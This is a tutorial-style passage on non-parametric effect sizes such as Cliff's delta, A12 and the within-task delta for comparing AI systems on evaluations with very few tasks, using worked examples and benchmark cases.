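# Cliff's delta and other non-parametric effect sizes for AI evaluations with only a handful of tasks

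## What does an evaluation with a handful of tasks measure?

An AI evaluation scores one or more AI systems on a set of problems. Many evaluations have hundreds of problems, but some have only five or ten because each problem is expensive to write, run or mark. Researchers who compare two systems on so few problems often report Cliff's delta, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how often one system's scores exceed the other's. It is an *effect size*, meaning that it measures how large a difference is rather than how surprising the difference would be by chance. It is also *non-parametric*, meaning that you can calculate it without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution, such as the normal (bell-shaped) curve.

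### Tasks, runs and scores

A *task* is one problem in an evaluation. A *system* is the model or agent being evaluated, including its tools and settings. A *run* is one attempt by a system at a task, and a *score* is the number or grade that the run earns. If a system makes several runs at a task, the evaluator has to combine their scores into one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) does this in the most common way, by taking the fraction of runs that succeeded. With a single run, that fraction is 1 if the system solved the task and 0 if it failed.

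Tasks in the same evaluation can also use different scales. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turned five papers from 2025 machine learning and language processing conferences into one task each. An AI system received each paper's data and code, without the paper's new method, and had to invent something better than the older methods that remained (the baselines). The main system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, ran three times on each task. Every task kept its original scale. One used accuracy in percent, and another used the average reward that a trained program collects, where the paper's own method reached about 4,100. An average of such numbers would be meaningless, so *ResearchGym* divided each score by the score of the paper's withheld method, which puts the human result at 1.0.

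Even on this common scale, the same score can represent different amounts of progress on different tasks. The system's best run on the accuracy task scored 0.94, which was worse than the baseline it started from. On the reward task, where the baseline was about 0.83, a score of 0.94 would have been a real improvement.

In First Proof, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not yet published. For its third batch, First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours each, with one run per problem. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1 and counted a solution as correct at 0.5 or better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached that mark on seven problems. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra and other models many times and checks their work,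 reached it on nine, which is why the tools count as part of the system. The weakest entrant reached it on none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the pass mark allows for small errors that a mathematician could readily fix, so the nine passing proofs were not necessarily all flawless.

### Why there are so few tasks

Good tasks are scarce. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers, narrowed them to 90 with a language model and some filters, and then checked those by hand and kept five. They note that comparable benchmarks have between two and seven tasks. *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* (2025) says curating tasks for a single agentic system can take up to several months and thousands of person-hours.

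Running the systems can also be expensive. Ndzomga reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent roughly $40,000 on nine benchmarks, with only one run per configuration. On one of those benchmarks, a set of software-engineering tasks, a single task cost from 8 cents to $32, depending on the system.

The price of a run probably no longer limits First Proof to ten problems, since GPT-6 Astra's attempt at the whole third batch cost $36. But grading the solutions of five systems required thirty expert reviewers, who met for two days. Twenty problems would require roughly twice as much of their time and ten more unpublished theorems.

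Researchers can build larger evaluations by using questions that are easier to mark or by automating part of the task construction. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of mathematics questions with a single final answer, which a language model can mark. A new monthly edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes one day of human review, and the August 2026 edition had 57 questions. However, such questions cannot show whether a system can write a complete proof. For long computer tasks, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) describes partly automated construction, which increased that benchmark from 46 tasks to 77. Evaluations tend to stay very small where neither method works yet, because a specialist has to write the task or judge the answer.

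### Two systems on five tasks

In an invented example, systems A and B each attempt the same five tasks once, and an expert scores every result out of 10 using a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |
| **Mean** | **6.0** | **4.0** |
| **Standard deviation** | **2.74** | **2.24** |

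The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. For A, the differences from the mean of 6 are −4, −1, 0, 2 and 3, and their squares add up to 30. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of scores, gives 7.5, and the square root is 2.74. (The smaller divisor corrects for scores lying a little closer to their own mean than to the true one.) For B, the squares add up to 20, so dividing by 4 gives 5, and the standard deviation is 2.24.

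A leads by two points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much scores vary anyway, and the usual way to take this into account is *Cohen's d*, the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a mean, $s$ is a standard deviation and $n$ is the number of scores. The pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{(30+20)/8} = 2.5$, so the two means are $d = 2/2.5 = 0.80$ pooled standard deviations apart.

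With few scores, d comes out too large on average. A small sample sometimes has an unusually small spread by luck, and dividing by a number that is too small inflates d by more than dividing by one that is too large shrinks it. *Hedges' g* corrects for this with a factor that depends only on the number of scores:

$$g \approx d\left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_A+n_B)-9}\right) = 0.80 \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{31}\right) = 0.72$$

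With five scores per system the correction takes off about a tenth. With fifty it would take off less than a hundredth.

The correction removes an average bias but does not reduce the uncertainty of any single result. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports a d of 1.27 between two systems on one type of prompt, but warns that with eight prompts per system, the conventional thresholds for d describe magnitude, not precision. In a small sample, the scores can also happen to be nearly identical, which brings the pooled standard deviation close to zero and can make d enormous. For this reason, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) treats g as undefined whenever the pooled standard deviation falls below 0.05.

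### The vocabulary of chance

An effect size of 0.72 or 0.80 describes only the ten scores it was computed from. Other statistics address how much chance could have affected those scores, and they share a few terms.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the two systems do not differ, so that any gap between their scores comes from chance, such as variation between runs or in how strictly a grader scores. A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

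The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeatedly collected new scores in the same way. For a mean, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores. A's mean of 6.0 has a standard error of $2.74/\sqrt{5} = 1.22$, and B's mean of 4.0 has a standard error of 1.00.

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For A's mean, the textbook method for five scores goes 2.78 standard errors either way, from 2.6 to 9.4, which covers most of the scale. The usual multiplier for large samples, 1.96, is unreliable with so few scores and would give too narrow a range, 3.6 to 8.4. In 2025 the evaluation platform MathArena had six models attempt the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and GPT-5 came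 first with 16 of 42 points. *MathArena* (2025) recommends caution in comparing models with similar scores there, because the confidence intervals for their ranks are wide with so few problems.

### What makes five scores awkward

Means, standard deviations and Cohen's d assume that equal differences in score represent equal differences in quality. Rubric scores may only be *ordinal*, meaning that they rank results without showing how far apart they are. An 8 is better than a 4 but not necessarily twice as good, and the step from 4 to 5 may not equal the step from 8 to 9.

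Referees for First Proof's second batch graded each solution as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. Some were unsure where minor ended and major began, so Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, told them to ask whether they would trust a specialist to repair the error without anyone checking the repair. That rule is sensible for sorting solutions, but it does not make the step from major to minor the same size as the step from minor to flawless.

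Suppose one system earns a flawless and a reject, and another earns a minor and a major. Coding flawless, minor, major and reject as 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives both systems a mean of 1.5. With 10, 9, 3 and 0, the second system leads by 6 to 5, and with 10, 6, 2 and 0, the first leads by 5 to 4. All three codings preserve the order of the grades, and the referees' judgements provide no basis for choosing between them.

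The spacing between scores is sometimes an explicit policy choice. First Proof introduced negative scores in its third batch to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one, so the gap between the scores for these two outcomes reflects an incentive the organisers wanted.

*LDP* (2026), which compares ways for AI agents to hand work to each other, uses a non-parametric significance test on the grounds that a language model's ratings from 1 to 10 are ordinal. This is inconsistent with its use of Cohen's d for effect sizes, which requires the distances between ratings to be meaningful. Accuracy and the share of software tests that a program passes do have equal steps, so a method that uses only the order of these scores loses information.

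Even on a scale with equal steps, a single odd score can distort d in a small sample. Suppose A's run on task 5 crashes and earns 0 where it would have earned 9. A's mean drops from 6.0 to 4.2, its standard deviation rises to 3.19, and d falls from 0.80 to 0.07. In First Proof's second batch, for example, a technical fault left ProofCouncil with a blank for one of the ten problems. An unusually high score for A can also lower d. If the scale had no upper limit and A had scored 29 on task 5, its lead would triple from two points to six, but d would fall from 0.80 to 0.77 because the same score also increases the standard deviation.

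In the ResearchGym results, one mean is far from the score of every run it averages. On a task about processing materials-science text, where the maximum was 100, the GPT-5 system's three runs averaged 13.95 with a standard deviation of 24.16. The best run scored 41.85, exactly three times the mean, so the other two must have counted as zero.

If scores are normally distributed, their mean and standard deviation describe the distribution completely, and 2.78 is the right multiplier for the interval above. Five scores are too few to show whether they are. The values 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9 could easily come from a normal distribution, from one in which every score from 0 to 10 is equally likely, or from a mix of good attempts and occasional failures. A normality test can seldom distinguish these with five values, so passing one is weak evidence that the scores are normally distributed. A normal distribution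 with A's mean and standard deviation would also put about 7% of scores above 10, the rubric's maximum.

A's two-point lead leaves three questions open. The first is how big the difference is in these ten scores, which is simple arithmetic once someone has picked a measure that suits the scale. The second is whether chance alone could have produced the difference. Answering that requires some assumption about what might have come out differently, such as another run or another grader. The third is whether A would also lead on tasks that nobody has tried. That depends mostly on how the evaluators chose the five tasks, which can't be worked out from the scores.

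## How is Cliff's delta computed, and what does the number mean?

The scores of systems A and B may only rank results, so a measure of the gap between the systems should not depend on the distances between scores. Cliff's delta avoids this because it uses only which of two scores is higher. Norman Cliff, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, presented it in *Dominance Statistics* (1993).

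### Ordinal questions and ordinal answers

Researchers who compare two groups often want to know whether scores in one tend to be higher than scores in the other. The usual t-test instead tests whether the two averages differ. Cliff's article, subtitled "Ordinal analyses to answer ordinal questions", argues that δ corresponds more directly to the researchers' question than a comparison of means does. Feng and Cliff (2004) make the same case in *Monte Carlo Evaluation of Ordinal d with Improved Confidence Interval*.

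The argument applies only to ordinal questions. Someone who wants to know how many more software tests one coding agent passes than another needs a difference in means instead.

Cliff promoted delta as an effect size and extended the methods for using it, but he did not discover it. As Feng and Cliff acknowledge, textbooks on non-parametric statistics had discussed it since at least 1979, and it is a rescaled version of a probability that Birnbaum proposed in 1956. Metsämuuronen (2025), in *Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size*, shows that it also equals, apart from its sign, a correlation that Cureton introduced in 1956. The counting behind it is also the basis of the rank-sum test, a significance test from the 1940s. Berry, Mielke and Johnston (2012), in a history of that test, find that researchers invented the test independently at least six times between 1945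 and 1952.

### Definition and dominance matrix

For a population of scores, meaning every score that a system could earn under the conditions of interest, the definition is

$$\delta = P(X_A > X_B) - P(X_A < X_B)$$

where $X_A$ and $X_B$ are random scores from A and B. For a sample, shares of pairs replace the probabilities:

$$\delta = \frac{\#(a_i > b_j) - \#(a_i < b_j)}{n_A\, n_B}$$

Here # means "the number of pairs in which", and $n_A n_B$ is the number of pairs that take one score from A and one from B. Cliff wrote *d* for the sample value. Many applied papers write δ for both the sample and population values, which avoids confusion with Cohen's d. Feng and Cliff note that the sample value is unbiased, meaning that its average over many random samples equals the population value, so δ needs no counterpart to Hedges' correction. A single sample value computed from five scores can still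 be far from the population value.

You can calculate δ by hand from a table with A's scores down the side and B's along the top. Each cell is +1 where A's score is higher, −1 where B's is higher and 0 where they are equal. These cells form the *dominance matrix*.

| | B: 1 | B: 3 | B: 4 | B: 5 | B: 7 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 2** | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| **A: 5** | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |
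| **A: 6** | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| **A: 8** | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| **A: 9** | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |

A is higher in 18 of the 25 pairs and lower in 6, and one pair is a tie. So

$$\delta = \frac{18 - 6}{25} = \frac{12}{25} = 0.48$$

This is also the mean of all 25 entries and of the five row means. Each row mean is the δ of one of A's scores against all of B's, so the table shows how each of A's scores contributes to the result. A's 8 and 9 exceed all of B's scores, while its 2 exceeds only B's 1.

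When the scores are sorted, the plus and minus signs form two blocks separated by a staircase-shaped boundary. *JMASM29* (Feng and Cliff, 2009) presents a program that prints this picture. Its example compares 25 scores from alcoholics with 25 from non-alcoholics, and δ is 0.39. The boundary runs roughly from one corner to the opposite one, with somewhat more plus signs than minus signs. If every score in one group exceeded every score in the other, the picture would contain only one sign.

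### Reading the number

A δ of 0.48 means that if you pick one of A's scores and one of B's at random, A's is higher 72% of the time and B's is higher 24% of the time, a difference of 48 percentage points. A δ of +1 means that every score of A exceeds every score of B, and −1 means the reverse. A δ of 0 means that A and B are equally likely to have the higher score.

For comparison, a random American man is taller than a random American woman 92% of the time, according to data cited in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator* (Ruscio and Gera, 2013). Ignoring ties, δ is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84. The gap between A and B is therefore much less consistent than the height gap between men and women.

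δ does not measure how far apart the scores are, so a δ of 0.48 does not mean that A is 48% better. It also does not mean that A wins 48% of comparisons.

Cliff's δ is also commonly misread as the degree to which two distributions do not overlap. Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, interpret it this way, so that a δ of 0.40 would mean 40% non-overlap. Suppose one system scores 5 on all four of its tasks and another scores 1, 1, 9 and 9. The two sets have no score in common, so they do not overlap, but δ is 0 because each system is higher in 8 of the 16 pairs. δ measures which system tends to score higher, so it can be 0 even when the two sets of scores are very different.

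The random pairs also mix tasks. Only five of the 25 compare A and B on the same task. The other 20 compare scores from different tasks, such as A's 6 on task 3 with B's 7 on task 5. The formula treats the scores as two separate groups and does not use the fact that both systems attempted the same tasks.

When there are few scores, δ can take only a few values. With 25 pairs and no ties, the difference between wins and losses is always odd, so the possible values are ±0.04, ±0.12, ±0.20 and so on in steps of 0.08. Values of 0 and 0.48 are possible only with a tie. If a stricter expert had given B 4.9 instead of 5 on task 4, δ would be 0.52, and if a more generous one had given 5.1, it would be 0.44.

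### Ties

Rubrics with whole-number scores produce many ties, and four-grade scales like the one First Proof's referees used in its second batch produce even more. An earlier measure had trouble with them. McGraw and Wong proposed the *common language effect size* (CL) in 1992 as the chance that a random score from one group exceeds a random score from the other. They calculated it by assuming that both groups follow normal distributions with equal variances. For A and B, their formula divides the difference in means by the square root of the summed variances:

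$$\mathrm{CL} = \Phi\left(\frac{6-4}{\sqrt{7.5+5}}\right) = \Phi(0.57) = 0.71$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A normal distribution is continuous, so two random scores from it are practically never identical, and the formula needs no rule for ties.

Real scores do need a rule for ties. Counting only wins gives A 18/25 = 0.72 and B 6/25 = 0.24, which add up to 0.96 because one pair is tied. The shortfall from 1 is small here, but if two systems both earned "minor revisions" on every problem, each would have a 0% chance of exceeding the other. Someone who saw only A's figure might conclude that A always loses. McGraw and Wong did propose a version for discrete scores, but their extensions of CL lose its simple interpretation, as Ruscio and Gera explain, because a value of 0.5 no longer always means that the groups are evenly matched.

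The solution that most researchers now use comes from Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*. Their *measure of stochastic superiority*, usually written A or A12, gives half credit for a tie, as if a coin toss settled it:

$$A_{12} = P(X_A > X_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X_A = X_B) = \frac{18 + 0.5}{25} = 0.74$$

For B, the value is (6 + 0.5)/25 = 0.26, and the two values now add up to 1. The measure works for any discrete or continuous scores that are at least ordinal. Many authors call it the *probability of superiority*, although some use that name for the share of wins alone.

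Cliff's delta needs no special rule. A tie adds 0 to the top of the fraction but still counts as a pair at the bottom, so it pulls δ towards 0. This has the same effect as half credit. In the supplement to *Recommendations for Analysing and Meta-Analysing Small Sample Size Software Engineering Experiments*, Kitchenham and Madeyski show why, using the shares of wins, ties and losses. Call them $w$, $t$ and $l$. They add up to 1, so

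$$2A_{12} - 1 = 2w + t - (w + t + l) = w - l = \delta$$

Rearranging gives A12 = (δ + 1)/2, so a δ of 0.48 corresponds to an A12 of (0.48 + 1)/2 = 0.74. The two measures contain the same information. A12 is easier to explain because it is a probability (with ties broken by a coin toss), while δ has the advantage of being zero when neither group tends to score higher.

*Goodman and Kruskal's gamma*, an older statistic, leaves out ties and divides by only the pairs that have a winner, which gives 12/24 = 0.50 for A and B. Metsämuuronen considers both approaches legitimate, but their results can differ considerably. Meissel and Yao compare teachers' ratings of pupils at two schools on a four-point scale, where a third of all pairs are ties. Their δ is 0.12, and gamma would be about 0.18. For comparing AI systems, δ is usually the better choice, because a high share of ties is itself evidence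 that the systems perform similarly, and gamma discards that evidence.

### The same number by other routes

The *Mann-Whitney U* is the count behind the rank-sum test. For A, it is the number of pairs that A wins plus half the number of ties, so U = 18.5. Dividing by the number of pairs gives A12, and therefore

$$\delta = \frac{2U}{n_A n_B} - 1 = \frac{2 \times 18.5}{25} - 1 = 0.48$$

U depends on how many scores there are. A value of 18.5 is fairly high with 25 pairs, where the maximum is 25, but would be very low with 100 pairs. If a study reports only U and the two sample sizes, readers can still compute δ as long as they know which system the U belongs to.

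For longer lists of scores, ranking is faster than comparing every pair. In this example, all ten scores get ranks from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). The two 5s would take ranks 5 and 6, so each gets the average, 5.5.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System** | B | A | B | B | A | B | A | B | A | A |
| **Rank** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

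A's ranks add up to 2 + 5.5 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 33.5. This total includes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 from ranking A's five scores among themselves. Subtracting 15 leaves the part that comes from outranking B, 33.5 − 15 = 18.5, which is U again. Kitchenham and Madeyski give a version that uses average ranks. A's average rank is 6.7 and B's is 4.3. Dividing the difference by the total number of scores and adding 0.5 gives 2.4/10 + 0.5 = 0.74, which is A12.

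*Somers' d* measures the association between two ordinal variables, here the system (coded 0 for B and 1 for A) and the score. A pair is *concordant* if the result with the higher code also has the higher score, and *discordant* if it has the lower score. There are 18 concordant and 6 discordant pairs, so Somers' d is (18 − 6)/25 = 0.48. Statistical packages usually print two versions, and only the one with the score as the dependent variable equals δ. The other divides by the number of pairs among all ten results whose scores differ, including pairs from the same system. There are 44 of these, so it equals 12/44 = 0.27.

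In machine learning, A12 is called the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with half credit for ties. A classifier that guessed from a score alone whether A or B had earned it, treating higher scores as evidence for A, would have an AUC of 0.74.

### Rescaling and extreme scores

Any transformation that preserves the order of all ten scores also preserves every entry in the dominance matrix, so it cannot change δ. Statisticians call this property *invariance under monotonic transformation*, and Cohen's d does not have it.

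| Change to the scores | Cohen's d | δ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Square every score | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Take the logarithm of every score | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Replace A's 9 with 90 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Replace A's 9 with 0 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Squaring the scores raises Cohen's d because it stretches the top of the scale, where A does best. Taking logarithms lowers d because it stretches the bottom, where A's 2 and B's 1 lie. If the rubric is only ordinal, a d of 0.87 is no more correct than one of 0.69.

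The same property solves the earlier problem with First Proof's grades, where the leader depended on how one turned the grades into numbers. Suppose one system gets a flawless and a reject, and another gets a minor and a major. The flawless beats both of the other system's grades and the reject loses to both, so δ is 0 under any coding that keeps the grades in order.

Replacing 9 with 90 does not change δ because A's 9 already exceeded all of B's scores. Cohen's d falls, as it did when A scored 29 on that task, and would keep falling towards 0.63 as the score rose further.

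The last row of the table shows that δ is robust to how far an outlier lies from the other scores, but not to an outlier at the wrong end of the ranking. A crash that turns A's 9 into a 0 also turns five wins into five losses, which lowers δ by 10/25. With five scores per system, changing any single score can move δ by up to 0.4.

Squaring the scores leaves Cliff's delta unchanged here because no score is negative, so their order stays the same. On the scale of First Proof's third batch, which runs from −1 to 1, squaring would make the worst score equal to the best.

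More importantly, the same transformation has to apply to all the scores. Suppose the expert had marked task 5 out of 20 instead of 10, so that A earned 18 and B earned 14. A still beats B on task 5, but B's 14 now exceeds A's 8 from task 4, so δ falls to 10/25 = 0.40. When tasks use different units, as in ResearchGym, δ can therefore depend on the common scale the researchers choose.

### Code, software and the sign

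The calculation takes a few lines in any programming language:

```
wins = 0
losses = 0
for each a in scores_A:
    for each b in scores_B:
        if a > b: wins = wins + 1
        if a < b: losses = losses + 1
delta = (wins - losses) / (number of scores_A * number of scores_B)
A12   = (delta + 1) / 2
```

Many languages store a missing score as a special value, NaN, that is neither greater nor less than any number, so this loop would silently count it as a tie with every score of the other system. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whether a failed run gets the lowest score or is left out of the comparison. Rounding can also make two averages that should be equal differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and the loop would then record a win instead of a tie.

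In R, the package *effsize* has a function `cliff.delta`. It also prints a verbal label such as "small" or "large", which rests on conventions separate from the calculation. Meissel and Yao built a free web calculator on top of it for people who do not program. *orddom*, a package by Rogmann of the University of Hamburg, reports δ, A12 and the plain share of wins side by side. Python users can get δ from the Mann-Whitney function in the SciPy library:

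```
u = scipy.stats.mannwhitneyu(A, B).statistic
delta = 2 * u / (len(A) * len(B)) - 1
```

These tools can give delta opposite signs because they differ in which group they subtract from which. In *effsize*, `cliff.delta(A, B)` compares the first group with the second and returns 0.48. The *orddom* manual defines each entry of the matrix as the sign of the second group's score minus the first's, so `orddom(A, B)` returns −0.48. This suits its intended use, in which the control group comes first and a positive result means that the treatment helped. Metsämuuronen found that even two functions in the same R package, *RProbSup*, gave 0.701 and 0.299 for the same data in January 2025.

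Another possible mistake in the Mann-Whitney calculation is to use the wrong system's U. Each system has its own, here 18.5 for A and 6.5 for B. Printed tables for the test traditionally use the smaller U, as did SciPy by default before version 1.7. The smaller U always gives a δ of zero or below, no matter which system was better.

Kitchenham and Madeyski warn that readers can misinterpret δ because authors seldom state its direction. They recommend showing the direction in the symbol, with one subscript for "new technique against control" and another for the reverse. Stating it in a sentence works equally well, as in "δ = 0.48, where positive values mean that A scored higher." The quickest way to check which direction a program uses is to run it on two lists with an obvious answer, such as 2, 3 against 0, 1, and see whether it returns +1 or −1.

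## What changes when the systems share tasks, tasks are repeated, or scores are pass or fail?

Because A and B attempted the same five tasks, each of A's scores can be paired with B's score on that task. A scored higher on all five (2 against 1, 5 against 3, 6 against 4, 8 against 5 and 9 against 7), yet δ is only 0.48.

### Comparing the systems task by task

The *within-task delta* uses only these matched pairs. It is the share of tasks on which A beats B, minus the share on which B beats A:

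$$\delta_w = \frac{\#(a_i > b_i) - \#(a_i < b_i)}{n}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores on task $i$, and $n$ is the number of tasks. For A and B, the formula gives (5 − 0)/5 = +1.00. Ties work as they do in the standard δ. In Meissel and Yao's example, three of five people improve, one gets worse and one stays the same, so the result is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. In R, *orddom* reports this value if you set `paired=TRUE`, and the manual page *pairedSampleDominance function* describes another program that reports it.

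The matched pairs are the diagonal of the dominance matrix. *orddom* also gives a separate delta for the other 20 pairs, which compare scores from different tasks. A wins 13 of these, loses 6 and ties one, which gives (13 − 6)/20 = 0.35. The standard δ is the average of the two deltas, weighted by the number of pairs:

$$\delta = \frac{5 \times 1.00 + 20 \times 0.35}{25} = 0.48$$

So four fifths of the weight comes from comparisons between different tasks, such as A's 2 on task 1 against B's 7 on task 5. B wins that comparison, but it mostly shows that task 1 was harder, since both systems did badly on task 1 and well on task 5.

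Larger differences in difficulty between tasks hide more of A's advantage. Suppose the scale had no upper limit and both systems earned 10 extra points on task 2, 20 on task 3, 30 on task 4 and 40 on task 5. A would still win every task by the same margin, but in every comparison between different tasks, the higher score would now be the one from the easier task. A would win 10 of these comparisons and lose 10, so δ would fall to 5/25 = 0.20. This is the lowest possible δ for a system that wins all five tasks, because A's lowest score must exceed at least one of B's, its second-lowest at least two, and so on, which guarantees 15 wins out of 25. With $n$ tasks the minimum is $1/n$, so a system could win all 50 tasks in an evaluation and have a δ of only 0.02.

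The within-task delta can also be smaller than the standard δ. If B had earned the same five scores in reverse order (7, 5, 4, 3, 1), A would lose task 1, tie task 2 and win the other three. The within-task delta would be 0.40, but the standard δ would still be 0.48 because it does not depend on which scores come from the same task. The within-task delta tends to be the larger of the two when the same tasks are hard for both systems, which one would expect in most AI evaluations.

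The within-task delta measures how much more often A outscores B than B outscores A when both systems attempt the same one of these tasks. The standard δ measures the same difference when the task for each system is picked separately. Few people would want to run that second comparison, but it indicates how large A's lead is relative to the variation between tasks. If B had scored exactly half a point less than A on every task, the within-task delta would still be +1.00, while the standard δ would be only 0.20.

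The within-task delta has an advantage when tasks use different units, as in ResearchGym, because it never compares scores from different tasks. Scoring task 5 on a 20-point scale, which lowered the standard δ to 0.40, leaves the within-task delta at +1.00. But the within-task delta relies on only five comparisons, so a single task that changes from a win to a loss moves it by 0.4, however narrow the win was.

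### Should matching make the effect look larger?

Researchers disagree about whether to report the larger number, a dispute that predates AI evaluations and also concerns Cohen's d. A leads by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 points on the five tasks, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Dividing the mean by that standard deviation instead of the pooled one raises d from 0.80 to 2.83, even though the scores are the same. *orddom* avoids this increase by using the ordinary standard deviations even for matched data, following a 1996 article by Dunlap and colleagues that warned of overestimated effects.

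Meissel and Yao apply the same reasoning to Cliff's delta. They accept that matching makes an estimate more reliable, but hold that there is "generally no justification for adjusting the magnitude of the effect". Their typical case is a class of pupils tested before and after a teaching programme. If every pupil improves slightly, the within-person delta is +1.00, even though the improvement is small compared with the differences between pupils. They therefore recommend the standard δ for most questions about change over time. They also warn that researchers often don't say whether they used the matching, which makes combining effect sizes from different studies risky. They allow exceptions where the research question calls for the within-person delta, such as in special education with few individuals.

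The case for matching is stronger in AI evaluations because both systems attempt identical tasks. On task 4, A and B received the same instructions, and the same rubric applied to both results. The spread of ability in a school is also a fact about its pupils that teachers care about, whereas the spread of difficulty among five tasks mostly reflects which tasks the evaluators happened to build. Adding one very easy and one very hard task could change the standard δ a lot even if the systems stayed the same. And someone choosing a system will give it a particular task, so they want to know which system would do better on that task.

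Kitchenham and Madeyski say that one version measures personal improvement and the other measures the difference between treatments. They expect the first to be larger whenever a participant's repeated scores are positively correlated, and insist that a meta-analysis should never mix the two. Treating them as separate measures seems the best way to resolve the dispute. For systems that share tasks, the within-task delta answers the more useful question, but Meissel and Yao are right that +1.00 does not mean that A is far better than B. A report can give both values, as long as it names them and does not compare one study's within-task delta with another's standard δ. Neither side objects to using the matching in a significance test, and exact tests for matched data exist.

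### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

Suppose each system runs each of the five tasks five times. This gives 25 scores per system and 25 × 25 = 625 pairs, but there are still only five tasks.

Treating the 25 scores as independent can make the p-value much too small. Suppose both systems are deterministic, so every run repeats the first exactly. Each of the original 25 pairs now occurs 25 times, giving 450 wins, 150 losses and 25 ties, and δ is still (450 − 150)/625 = 0.48. The extra runs add no information, but the p-value of the rank-sum test, which assumes independent scores, falls from 0.25 to about 0.003.

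Real systems vary between runs, but often not by much. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

Zhou and colleagues measured this consistency with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from differences between problems rather than between runs at the same problem. If there are $R$ runs per problem, treating them all as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of

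$$\sqrt{1 + (R-1)\rho}$$

The median ρ was 0.744, so with five runs the factor is $\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.744} = 1.99$. Measuring it directly by resampling whole problems gave 2.05. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

The same formula suggests that 25 runs on five tasks would carry about as much information about one system's average as six independent scores, since 25 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.744 is 6.3. This is only a rough guide, because ρ depends on the tasks and the settings. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), and few of their problems were of middling difficulty. In a matched comparison, difficulty that affects both systems equally also cancels out, so the consistency of A's lead from run to run matters instead.

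All of this concerns evidence about other tasks of the same kind. If the question is only how well a system does on these exact tasks, pooling errs in the opposite direction, because it treats stable differences between tasks as random noise. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were then about twice as wide as they should be. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) found a similar pattern with a small coding agent that ran eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of 512 runs. The agent failed all eight runs on 83 tasks and passed all eight on 10. The standard formula for independent runs gives each session's pass rate a standard error of 1.75 percentage points, but the variation within tasks implied only 1.01. The agent passed 103 runs in one session and 97 in the other, which fits the smaller figure.

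Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on scores for the tested tasks, but they are a poor substitute for more tasks. Zhou and colleagues estimate that even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%.

### Two ways to handle repeated runs

One remedy is to average each system's runs on each task first, which leaves five scores per system. The other is to compute δ separately for each task and average the five values. The invented runs below have the same task averages as the original scores.

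| Task | A's runs | B's runs | A's mean | B's mean | δ within the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 8 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 9 | 7 | 0.92 |

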